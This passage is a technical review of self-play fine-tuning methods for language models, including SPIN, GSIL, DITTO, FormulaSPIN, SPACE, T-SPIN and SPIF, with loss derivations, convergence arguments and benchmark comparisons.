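Coding and truthfulness scores continued to improve, but the mathematics score ended below its first-round level, which the paper attributes to possible overfitting. The MT-Bench changes are too small to interpret, since *SimPO* found that this benchmark separates methods poorly and that small differences may be random.

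### Anthropic-HH and the comparison with DPO

A second experiment used Pythia-2.8b, a smaller model, and Anthropic-HH, a set of 170,000 dialogues in which people marked the more helpful or harmless of two answers. Xiao and colleagues again trained only on the preferred answers. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the preferred answers from the test set. It chose GSIL's answers about 60% of the time, more often than it chose those of the base model, SFT or SPIN.

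A perfect imitator would win half of these comparisons, because its answers would come from the same distribution as the answers they are compared with. A win rate of 60% means that the policy departed from the demonstrations in a way GPT-4 preferred. Overshooting could cause this, and so could sampling at a low temperature, which makes a model's most likely answers more frequent. GPT-4 also sometimes misjudges helpfulness. In one published example, a user asks for an executive's home address. SPIN's model offers to check the directory, while GSIL's model replies that it is not sure what the user means. GPT-4 judged the confused reply more helpful because it avoided a possible harm.

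Xiao and colleagues also report that GSIL outperformed DPO on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HumanEval, even though DPO also used the rejected answers. For mathematics, however, DPO is a weak baseline. *SimPO* trained several methods on UltraFeedback preferences from what appears to be the same starting model, and DPO lowered its GSM8K score from 28.13% to 21.76%. Other methods that use preference labels did much better, including SLiC-HF at 33.74%, KTO at 38.51% and ORPO at 42.15%, all above GSIL's 31.84%. In conversation, DPO scored higher than GSIL, with 7.3 on MT-Bench against 6.89.

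GSIL did not train on losing answers in these experiments, but its demonstrations were still selected using preference judgements. Each UltraFeedback demonstration is the highest-scoring of four candidates rated by GPT-4, and each Anthropic-HH demonstration is the answer a person preferred. An ordinary collection of demonstrations, with one unranked answer per prompt, would not have had this selection.

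## What does a model gain by training against its own answers?

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the baseline that GSIL beat in the experiments above, was the first widely used method of this kind. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* as a game between a language model and an earlier copy of itself. They took the idea from programs such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves.

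### Two players that are the same model

The game has a main player, which scores answers, and an opponent, which writes them. The opponent is π_t, the model from the previous round. The main player's score f(x, y) should be higher for demonstrations than for the opponent's answers, so training minimises

E[ℓ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′))], with y drawn from π_data and y′ from π_t

Chen and colleagues use the logistic loss, ℓ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)). The simpler loss ℓ(d) = −d has no minimum, so continued training could drive the scores of the opponent's answers towards minus infinity.

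The opponent then improves by writing answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving away from π_t:

max over π: E_π[f(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_t)

This is the reward-minus-penalty objective from the previous section, and its solution is proportional to π_t · exp(f/β). GAIL would need reinforcement learning for this step. SPIN avoids it by allowing only scores of the form f = β · log(π_θ/π_t). Substituting that score into the solution gives π_t · (π_θ/π_t) = π_θ, so the policy inside the best score is already the improved opponent. One loss therefore trains both players:

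L_SPIN(θ) = E[log(1 + e^(−Δ))], where Δ = β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))

This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. (Chen and colleagues write λ for β.)

Suppose training raises the log-probability of a demonstration from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the model's own answer from −30 to −35. With β = 0.1, Δ rises from 0 to 0.7 and the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.40. The pair's weight in the gradient, 1 − σ(Δ), falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

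Like DPO, SPIN uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it needs no shift γ. But the loss also falls if the demonstration and the model's own answer both become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the model's own answer falls faster.

A round of SPIN follows the same steps as a round of GSIL, except that it pairs each sampled answer with the demonstration for the same prompt and minimises L_SPIN. In later rounds, Chen and colleagues also keep the pairs from the previous round.

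### What the convergence theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove that training can stop only at the demonstrators' distribution, π_data. They assume that some setting of the weights reproduces π_data exactly, and that ℓ is convex and decreasing with a negative slope at zero. If π_t equals π_data, no policy has a lower loss than π_t, for any β. Demonstrations and self-generated answers then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely in either order. Because ℓ is convex, the loss is lowest when both answers in a pair score equally.

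If π_t differs from π_data, then π_data has a lower loss than π_t when β is small enough. The average gap between π_data's scores for the demonstrations and for the opponent's answers is β(KL(π_data‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖π_data)). This gap is positive, and a small positive gap lowers the loss.

The theorem does not show that repeated rounds reach π_data. For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues also derive the exact result of a round, which is proportional to π_t · (π_data/π_t)^(1/β), the overshoot formula from the previous section. They started with β = 0.1, which makes the factor 1 − 1/β equal to −9, so exact rounds would move further from the data each time. But their training took only small steps towards each optimum, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10^(−7) and two passes through the data per round. In the final round they raised β to 5, which makes the factor 0.8.

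### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a Mistral-7B model already fine-tuned on UltraChat. They took 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and used the first answer in each conversation as the demonstration. They describe SPIN as making fuller use of human-annotated data, but OpenAI's chat models wrote the UltraChat dialogues, so the demonstrations came from a stronger model.

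The table gives their scores on the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning through sentence completion, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
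| SPIN, round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of the total gain, while scores on Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly lower. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds.

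The DPO model started from the same point but trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs ranked by GPT-4. SPIN overtook the DPO model's average in round 2 without any preference labels or new prompts. Running DPO after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average to 64.05, so the labels were still useful.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model needed new rounds or just more training. They kept training on the answers from round 1 and found that most of the improvement came in the first two epochs. Further epochs did little harm, but the model never reached the level of round 2. They conclude that new rounds are necessary. However, a new round in their setup adds fresh answers, replaces the frozen reference with a newer model, and doubles the number of training pairs, so this comparison cannot separate the three effects.

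Later tests of SPIN found smaller gains. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, SPIN on UltraFeedback demonstrations raised GSM8K by only half a point. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* compares three rounds of SPIN with ordinary SFT on 50,000 UltraChat examples. Averaging its four benchmarks gives:

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
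| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

That paper used SPIN as a baseline for a competing method, and its four benchmarks leave out GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where Chen and colleagues saw most of their gains. SFT also improved all three models, whereas Chen and colleagues started with a model that had already learned what it could from SFT on UltraChat. SPIN may therefore be more useful after SFT than as a replacement for it.

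### What self-generated answers add

Samples from π_t show where the model currently puts its probability, and comparing them with the demonstrations shows where it puts too much. The samples themselves contain no new information about the demonstrators.

SFT also lowers the probability of alternatives, but only after text that the demonstrator wrote. Once the model begins an answer that no demonstrator would begin, the SFT data contain no example of what should follow.

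In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration starts with a disclaimer that current data are unavailable, then mentions buses, trains and taxis. The starting model instead claimed that 55% of commuters drive and 23% use public transport, figures it may have invented. SFT on the demonstration never trains the model on a sentence that begins with those figures, but SPIN does because it includes the model's whole answer in the training set as one to avoid. After one round of SPIN, the model gave the disclaimer and left out the percentages.

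Another example shows a less complete correction. A user asks how the economic growth of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns, and the demonstration again declines to give figures. By the third round, the model had learned to open with the same disclaimer but not to avoid unsupported numbers. It went on to quote a growth rate of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 report by PwC.

As with GSIL, the first update of a round points in the same direction, on average, as an SFT update. Once the policy moves away from π_t, training concentrates on the pairs where the policy still favours its own answer.

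### When the model's own answer is also right

SPIN treats every self-generated answer as worse than the demonstration, even answers that are as good or better. With unlimited demonstrations this would do no harm, because an answer that demonstrators and the model give equally often would be preferred as often as it was rejected. But most datasets have a single demonstration per prompt, so a good alternative appears only as a rejected answer.

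Spreadsheet formulas make this problem measurable because software can run a formula and check its result. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on NL2Formula, a dataset of 70,799 questions about tables with a reference formula for each. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same total. If one question's reference uses SUM and another's uses plus signs, SPIN may reward each form on one question and penalise it on the other.

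Xie estimates that 15–20% of generated formulas differ from the reference but give the same result, but the paper's counts for each round imply about 12%. Even so, a large share of the comparisons that affect training are misleading. In the first round, 71.4% of the generated formulas were identical to the reference, and identical pairs contribute nothing to the SPIN gradient. Of the rest, about 44% gave the correct result. By the fourth round, this share had risen to about 51% because the model was making fewer real mistakes.

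FormulaSPIN runs each generated formula and weights its pair accordingly:

- Formulas identical to the reference, and formulas that fail to run, get a weight of 0.
- Formulas that give a wrong result get a weight of 1.
- Formulas that give the right result in a different form get a small weight, equal to 0.25 times their share of all the formulas that run and differ from the reference.

Xie keeps a small penalty on equivalent formulas so that the model learns the style of the references, which he thinks are usually shorter and more idiomatic.

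| Training | Identical to reference (%) | Correct result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2 | 81.1 |
| SFT, then SPIN | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| FormulaSPIN, weight 0 for equivalents | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| FormulaSPIN, weight 0.10 | 72.3 | 85.4 |
| FormulaSPIN, adaptive weight | **74.9** | **87.1** |

Ordinary SPIN still improved on SFT, so the bad comparisons removed only part of its gain. Its exact-match score peaked at 71.9% in the second round and fell to 70.6% by the fourth, while FormulaSPIN's kept rising. Removing equivalent formulas from the losing side raised the share of correct results from 82.4% to 86.9%, though this version also ignored formulas that failed to run. Restoring a small penalty added only 0.2 points to correctness and mainly affected exact matches, which measure whether the model writes formulas the way the reference does.

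The advantage of the adaptive weight is harder to explain. Xie describes it as a curriculum that moves from correctness to style, but by the published counts the weight barely changes, from about 0.13 in the first round to 0.14 in the fourth. It also stays close to the fixed weight of 0.10, which scored 2.6 points lower on exact matches. The paper gives two different first-round scores for FormulaSPIN, 68.5% and 70.1%, so differences of a point or two may not be reliable.

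*SPFT-SQL* (2025) uses a similar check for SQL database queries. Its loss contrasts correct queries with incorrect ones from a weaker version of the model, so the model learns from actual errors. Xie argues that equivalent answers are rare in SQL, which is surprising because the NL2Formula questions were converted from SQL datasets.

### Does the demonstrator set a ceiling?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how good the model can become. SPIN trains the model to match π_data, so a model that reached this target would match the demonstrator, and SPIN could not improve it further. Their benchmark gains do not test this limit, because the gains are measured against the starting model and not against the OpenAI models that wrote the demonstrations.

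The FormulaSPIN data show that the limit can matter well before a model matches its demonstrator overall. Xie inspected 500 references and found that about 18% could be shorter or more idiomatic. When he built preference pairs for the DPO baseline, GPT-4.1 compared formulas that gave the same result, and it judged the model's own formula better in 28.8% of all pairs. In such cases, SPIN trains the model away from its better formula.

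Running the formulas only partly removes this ceiling. Because equivalent formulas get a weight of 0, the model can keep a better way of writing a correct formula. But FormulaSPIN counts a result as correct only if it matches the reference's result, so a model that corrects a mistaken reference still receives the full penalty. For essays or advice, usually no program can make even this limited check.

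### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

Treating every self-generated answer as worse is more reasonable when the aim is to copy one person's style. An email can be perfectly good and still be wrong for a user who would never write it that way. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) for this case, with fewer than ten demonstrations. It builds a large set of comparisons from them:

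1. Run a few steps of SFT on the demonstrations and keep this model as the frozen reference throughout training.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model and store them.
3. Draw training pairs from the stored answers. In 70% of pairs, a demonstration beats an answer from the current model. In 20%, a demonstration beats an answer from an earlier round. In the other 10%, a newer answer beats an older one.
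4. Update the model with the DPO loss and return to step 2.

To prevent overfitting, the model trains against its older answers as well as its latest ones. The comparisons between rounds rank the oldest answers lowest because the method assumes that the model improves each time. That assumption sometimes fails. Shaikh and colleagues saw performance drop slightly in the second round, then improve in later rounds.

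They tested DITTO on 20 authors, ten from a collection of emails and blog posts (CMCC) and ten from a collection of news articles (CCAT). Each model started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and was trained on seven texts by one author. They then gave GPT-4 a real text by that author and asked which of two models' outputs resembled it more. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons that each method won. Few-shot prompting means putting the author's seven texts into the prompt.

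| Method | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, few-shot prompting | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4, few-shot prompting | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| DITTO | **71.7** | **82.5** |

DITTO's average win rate was about 20 percentage points higher than SPIN's and 12 points higher than SFT's. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with few-shot GPT-4 on CMCC. SPIN did worse than SFT on both datasets, so self-generated answers alone did not make up for having so few demonstrations.

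People also preferred DITTO in a study where 16 participants each wrote four demonstration emails and then judged outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, few-shot GPT-4 51.6%, and GPT-4 with prompts the participants wrote themselves 46.9%. Because they were specialised, DITTO models often refused to write programs, and one replied that it had no idea how to write code. Switching off the small set of added weights when a request was unrelated restored that ability.

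Shaikh and colleagues also argue that DITTO can outperform the demonstrator. They prove that it does so if

J(π*) − E_data[r] > α · KL(π̂‖π*) − α · KL(π̂‖π_ref)

where r is the user's true reward, π̂ is the trained policy, π_ref is the frozen reference and α is the weight on the KL penalty. J is the expected reward minus that penalty, and π* is the policy that maximises J. But J(π̂) equals J(π*) − α · KL(π̂‖π*), and substituting this into the condition turns it into E_π̂[r] > E_data[r]. The condition is therefore the claim itself in another form, and it gives no separate reason to expect the model to surpass the demonstrator. Shaikh and colleagues also define the expert as the policy with the highest expected reward, which would make surpassing it impossible. Their experiments compare training methods with one another and do not test whether users prefer DITTO's emails to their own.

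In each round, SPIN both samples new answers and replaces the reference with the latest model. Shaikh and colleagues tested these changes separately in ablations on CMCC. Their full method, which samples new answers but keeps the reference frozen, had a win rate of 70.1%. Sampling all the self-generated answers at the start lowered this to 57.3%, so new answers helped. Removing comparisons with earlier rounds' answers from training lowered it to 63.6%. Replacing the reference with the latest model each round lowered it the most, to 45.8%, and Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting was the cause.

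## Why can repeated rounds make the model worse, and what prevents it?

SPIN's average score rose in all four rounds of Chen and colleagues' experiments, but in later experiments the gains stopped or reversed. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) each report five rounds of SPIN on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. Both papers have the same lead author, Yibo Wang, and each proposes a replacement for SPIN. The starting models were Mistral-7B, which had no chat training, and Zephyr-7B, the UltraChat-trained model that Chen and colleagues used.

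The table shows SPIN's average score over ten benchmarks. The papers have only eight of the ten in common, so scores can be compared within a row but not between papers.

| SPIN run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | **49.33** | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| 2025 paper, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | **48.25** | 47.78 | 47.26 |
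| 2026 paper, Mistral-7B | 42.51 | **42.60** | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| 2026 paper, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | **41.14** | 40.92 | 40.62 |

Every run peaks by the third round. The later declines are small on average but larger on individual benchmarks. In the first row, the GSM8K score reached 40.26% in round 3 and ended at 34.70%, three points below the untrained model. The sharpest drop came from a variant that replaces SPIN's logistic loss with the squared loss of IPO, a relative of DPO. On Zephyr-7B, its GSM8K score fell from 32.26% to 16.72% between rounds 2 and 3.

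Some of this change may be ordinary variation between training runs. For SPIN on Mistral-7B in round 2, one paper reports 32.85% on GSM8K and the other 39.67%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length, the final Zephyr-7B scores are 11.75% and 22.88%. The set-ups appear to be nearly the same, so a one-point drop in a single run's average is weak evidence of instability.

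### Demonstrations can become less likely

SPIN's loss depends only on the gap Δ between the scores of a demonstration and a self-generated answer. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, the demonstration's log-probability rose by 2 and that of the model's own answer fell by 5, so Δ was 0.7. Δ is also 0.7 if the demonstration's log-probability falls by 1 and that of the model's own answer falls by 8. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has become less likely to give the demonstration.

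In the first round of SPIN, Wang and colleagues observed that the implicit rewards of demonstrations and self-generated answers both fell, and that the gap between them grew because the rewards of self-generated answers fell faster. A negative reward for a demonstration means its probability is lower than at the start of the round. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability goes to answers in neither set, which may be worse than both.

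The T-SPIN paper, *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, instead compares the log-likelihoods themselves. In SPIN's first round, demonstrations were more likely than self-generated answers, but in the next two rounds they were less likely. For nearly half the training examples in round 2, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues call this a misalignment between training and generation, because the model generates text according to its log-likelihoods.

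This is weaker evidence of a fault than the falling rewards. If a demonstration's log-probability rises from −60 to −50 while that of the model's own answer falls from −30 to −35, both changes are in the right direction. The demonstration has the higher reward, even though it is still less likely than the model's answer. Length also affects the comparison, because each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. A perfect imitator would not favour demonstrations over its own fresh answers, since both would come from the same distribution and have the same average log-likelihood.

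### Does SPIN's loss become constant?

Both papers attribute the instability mainly to a vanishing training signal. If a self-generated answer y′ is identical to the demonstration y, their scores cancel, so Δ is zero and the loss on that pair is log 2 for every policy. The papers conclude that as the model improves, SPIN's whole objective becomes constant, so any policy is optimal.

The statement about identical pairs is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A model that has matched its demonstrators produces answers from the same distribution, not the same answer to each prompt. Suppose π_t = π_data, and let

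r(y) = β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) and Δ = r(y) − r(y′)

Here y and y′ are independent draws from one distribution, so the average of Δ is zero. Jensen's inequality, which puts the average of a convex function at or above the function of the average, then gives

E[ℓ(Δ)] ≥ ℓ(E[Δ]) = ℓ(0)

If ℓ is strictly convex, as the logistic loss is, the two sides are equal only when Δ is always zero. Then r(y) is the same for every answer, so π_θ is a constant multiple of π_t. Both sum to one, so π_θ = π_t, and the current policy is the only optimum. With the linear loss ℓ(Δ) = −Δ, the average loss is zero for every policy, and the papers' claim is true.

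As a check, suppose demonstrators and the frozen model both choose between two answers with equal probability. At β = 1, the policy (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.693. Moving to (0.6, 0.4) raises the loss to 0.703, and the increase comes entirely from the half of the pairs whose answers differ.

The 2025 paper gives SPIN's loss as ℓ(r(y)) − ℓ(r(y′)), whereas Chen and colleagues define it as ℓ(r(y) − r(y′)). Under the 2025 version, the two averages would cancel whenever the distributions matched, so the loss really would be constant. The 2026 paper gives the correct pairwise loss, but its argument still relies on a pair of identical responses.

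A weaker version of their concern does survive. For small departures from π_t, the logistic loss is approximately

log 2 + (β²/4) · Var[log(π_θ/π_t)]

At β = 0.1, the penalty for leaving the right policy is a hundredth of what it is at β = 1. In the two-answer example, moving to (0.6, 0.4) raises the loss by only 0.0001. A real dataset also has one demonstration and usually one self-generated answer per prompt, so even a perfect model could lower its training loss by memorising which answer happened to have which label. Because the penalty is so small, this overfitting could make the model worse even if the loss never becomes constant.

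Identical pairs are usually rare, but they are common with spreadsheet formulas. Xie found that over the rounds of FormulaSPIN, the share of generated formulas identical to the reference rose to 76.1%, while syntax errors fell from 4.6% to 1.8%. On Sheetpedia, a set of spreadsheet questions from outside the training data, exact matches rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed within 0.3 points of that level. A shrinking supply of informative pairs explains such a plateau well, but a fall, such as ordinary SPIN's in the same study, must have another cause.

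### Rewards without a limit

With unlimited data, the best score for an answer is a finite log-ratio. But in a finite dataset, a demonstration may appear only as the winning answer, and the logistic loss then keeps falling as Δ grows. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* identifies this unbounded reward as a weakness of SPIN. It is most harmful when the demonstration is no better than the model's own answer, because the model then learns a preference that doesn't reflect quality.

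In the same paper's plot of SPIN's training, the gradient norm starts near 10⁴ and soon drops to about 10⁻⁴. If the shrinking weight on each pair, 1 − σ(Δ), accounted for the whole drop, Δ would be about 19, which at β = 0.1 is a difference of 190 between the two log-ratios. The gradient therefore shrinks because the model separates the pairs too well, which is almost the opposite of its answers becoming indistinguishable from the demonstrations.

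A limit on the gap does not by itself prevent a collapse. The IPO variant that lost half its GSM8K score minimises

E[(log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)) − 1/(2τ))²]

The constant τ sets a finite target for the gap between the two log-ratios, and overshooting it raises the loss. But both log-ratios can still fall together, because the loss depends only on the gap.

### SPACE scores each answer separately

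SPACE (Self-PlAy via Noise Contrastive Estimation) replaces the pairwise comparison with a classification of each answer. For every demonstration it uses μ self-generated answers, where μ is called the generation ratio. With r = log(π_θ/π_t), the loss is

L_SPACE(θ) = −E_data[log σ_μ(r)] − μ · E_πt[log σ_{1/μ}(−r)], where σ_μ(a) = 1/(1 + μ · e^(−a))

The factor μ can move into the exponent:

σ_μ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − log μ))) = σ(r − log μ)

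σ_{1/μ}(−r) = 1/(1 + e^(r − log μ)) = 1 − σ(r − log μ)

With f = log(π_θ/π_t) − log μ, the loss becomes

L_SPACE(θ) = −E_data[log σ(f)] − μ · E_πt[log(1 − σ(f))]

This is GSIL's logistic loss with β = 1, a shift of γ = −log μ, and a weight of μ on the self-generated answers. At μ = 1, the value in the main experiments, the two losses are identical. Wang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, SPACE is the first method to use noise-contrastive estimation in self-play fine-tuning, but GSIL appeared the year before. However, SPACE handles unequal numbers of answers more consistently. Its weight and shift both follow from Bayes' rule, so its optimum is π_data for any μ.

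SPACE penalizes the two scores separately, so its loss depends on the level of each score, not just the gap between them. With μ = 1, the loss is 0.13 when the demonstration's score rises by 2 and the score of the model's own answer falls by 5. It is 1.31 when the scores fall by 1 and 8. SPIN's loss is the same for both outcomes. In the experiments, the rewards of demonstrations under SPACE rose in the first round and fluctuated around zero in later rounds.

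The gradient contributed by a single answer u shows where training stops:

−[μπ_t(u)/(π_θ(u) + μπ_t(u))] · (π_data(u) − π_θ(u)) · ∇log π_θ(u)

An answer's probability rises while it is below the demonstrators' probability and falls while it is above. (The theorem in the paper has π_t where the last bracket needs π_θ, but the proof in the appendix reaches the right expression.)

Wang and colleagues also prove that the loss has its minimum at π_data and that a model which has reached π_data stays there in the next round. Both results assume unlimited data and a model able to represent π_data. They distinguish SPACE from SPIN less clearly than the paper suggests, because at β = 1 an exact round of SPIN also ends at π_data, and by the Jensen argument the model then stays there.

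The choice of β may explain much of the stability. SPIN's usual β of 0.1 puts the optimum of a round far beyond the data. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* proves that exact SPIN rounds shrink KL(π_data‖π_t) by a factor of at least 1 − 1/β, but only for β ≥ 1. At SPACE's β = 1, a demonstration's weight falls below 1% once the log-probability of the whole answer has risen by 5, which limits how much each round changes the model. Running SPIN at β = 1 would show how much of the benefit comes from β rather than from separate penalties.

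The averages below cover the ten benchmarks of the 2025 paper.

| SPACE | Mistral-7B average | Mistral-7B GSM8K | Mistral-7B IFEval | Zephyr-7B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 37.68 | 23.63 | 44.88 |
| Round 1 | 50.18 | 41.32 | 26.96 | 47.42 |
| Round 2 | 51.48 | 45.41 | 31.51 | 48.06 |
| Round 3 | 51.83 | 45.55 | 33.01 | 48.46 |
| Round 4 | 52.03 | 45.84 | 33.19 | 48.69 |
| Round 5 | **52.43** | **46.02** | **35.90** | **49.00** |

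SPACE improved both models in every round. GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA account for about three-quarters of the gain on Mistral-7B. On Zephyr-7B, SPACE's final average was only 0.75 points above SPIN's best round, so stopping SPIN at that round would have given nearly the same average. GSIL's GSM8K score was slightly lower after three rounds than after one, so a classification loss does not guarantee steady improvement.

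### Fresh answers or more answers?

Wang and colleagues tested whether new rounds were necessary by continuing to train on the round 1 answers. Performance rose a little, then levelled off below the round 2 result. They conclude that the model had exhausted the fixed set and needed better self-generated answers. As in Chen and colleagues' version of this test, round 2's better result could also come from the new frozen model, which resets every score to zero and restores the weights that had shrunk during the previous round.

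They also varied the generation ratio on Mistral-7B. The table gives average scores and the hours each round took on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Generation ratio μ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hours to generate | Hours to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | **51.83** | 0.83 | 3.20 |
| 3 | **51.25** | **51.80** | **51.83** | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 6.20 | 12.23 |

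Extra answers helped in the first round, but the advantage was gone by the third. Three rounds at a ratio of 1 took about 12 hours and matched three rounds at a ratio of 3, which took about 34 hours. The extra answers also changed which tasks the model did well on. In round 1, a ratio of 7 raised IFEval from 26.96% to 36.93%, but by round 3 it had lowered GSM8K from 45.55% to 41.49%.

One reason to expect diminishing returns from adding self-generated answers is that they make SPACE's expected update more like ordinary fine-tuning. As μ grows, the weight on each demonstration approaches one, and the total weight on self-generated answers approaches π_θ/π_t. The average of (π_θ/π_t) · ∇log π_θ over answers from π_t is zero, so only the SFT gradient remains.

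### T-SPIN adds the initial model's answers

T-SPIN (Triplet-based Self-Play fIne-tuNing) keeps pairwise comparisons but adds a third answer, y₀, which the initial model writes before the first round. For a request to write a thank-you card to an organisation, the initial model in one example produced a list of ten questions about the organisation. By round 3 the model was writing a letter. The loss compares the demonstration with the previous-round answer y′, and y′ with y₀:

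L_T-SPIN(θ) = E[log(1 + e^(−Δ₁))] + w · E[log(1 + e^(−Δ₂))]

Δ₁ = β · (log π_θ(y|x) − log π_θ(y′|x)) and Δ₂ = β · (log π_θ(y′|x) − log π_θ(y₀|x))

Wang and colleagues set β = 1, with w = 0 in the first round, when y′ and y₀ come from the same model, and w = 0.1 afterwards. (Their paper uses α for β and β for w.) The comparison with y₀ still provides a gradient when y and y′ are identical. Like DITTO's comparisons between rounds, it relies on the assumption that newer answers are better than older ones.

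The frozen model π_t does not appear in either score. It disappears because the opponent's objective has an entropy bonus where SPIN has a penalty for leaving π_t:

max over π: E_π[f(x, y)] + β · H(π)

The solution is proportional to exp(f/β), so setting f = β · log π_θ makes the policy its own best opponent. Not keeping a frozen model in memory leaves room for the third answer with little extra overhead.

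Removing π_t makes the score agree with the log-likelihood, but it also moves the optimum away from the data. Without the y₀ term, the best pairwise scores are still log(π_data/π_t) plus a constant, so at β = 1 the optimal policy is proportional to π_data/π_t, with no factor of π_t to cancel the denominator. In the earlier three-answer example, where demonstrators give (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the frozen model gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the optimum is about (0.10, 0.26, 0.64). An exact second round would return the policy to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If π_t already equalled π_data, the optimal policy would be uniform over all answers, so a language model would generate gibberish. The y₀ term changes these optima but does not in general make π_data one of them.

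Wang and colleagues do not prove that T-SPIN converges. Its stability in practice must depend on taking small training steps and stopping long before the optimum.

| T-SPIN | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | **43.47** |
| Zephyr-7B, without y₀ | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | **41.79** |
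| Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | **45.02** |

The average rose in every round on both models. Without y₀, it dipped in round 2 and ended 1.7 points lower, while GSM8K fell from 36.20% to 29.89% and later rose to 41.71%. The version without y₀ still finished above SPIN's 40.62, which suggests that dropping π_t helped too. Putting π_t back while keeping y₀ gave a lower average in every round.

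Two benchmarks account for nearly nine-tenths of the total gain on Zephyr-7B. IFEval rose from 2.76% to 31.08% and GSM8K from 25.85% to 40.67%. The starting IFEval score is suspiciously low, since Mistral-7B scored 23.63% on the same evaluation without any chat training. A mismatch between Zephyr's usual prompt format and the test could produce such a score, and part of T-SPIN's gain may come from fixing that mismatch.

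T-SPIN and SPACE finish with similar average scores on the eight benchmarks that the two papers share. On Mistral-7B, both final averages are about 51. On Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN leads by 1.8 points, nearly all of it from IFEval.

### SPIF gives the rewards fixed targets

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* limits the implicit reward directly. Its method, self-play imitation finetuning (SPIF), starts from a reward that should be high on demonstrations and low on the model's answers, with a penalty on large values:

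max over r: E_data[r] − E_πt[r] − (c/2) · (E_data[r²] + E_πt[r²])

The best reward for each answer is (1/c) · (π_data − π_t)/(π_data + π_t), which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. At that reward, the objective measures a χ² divergence, an average squared difference between distributions, between the demonstrators and an even mixture of demonstrators and model. Completing the square turns the maximisation into a regression. Substituting the implicit reward r = β · log(π_θ/π_t) gives

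L_SPIF(θ) = ½ · E_data[(r − 1/c)²] + ½ · E_πt[(r + 1/c)²] + (ζ/2) · E[(log(π_θ/π_t))²]

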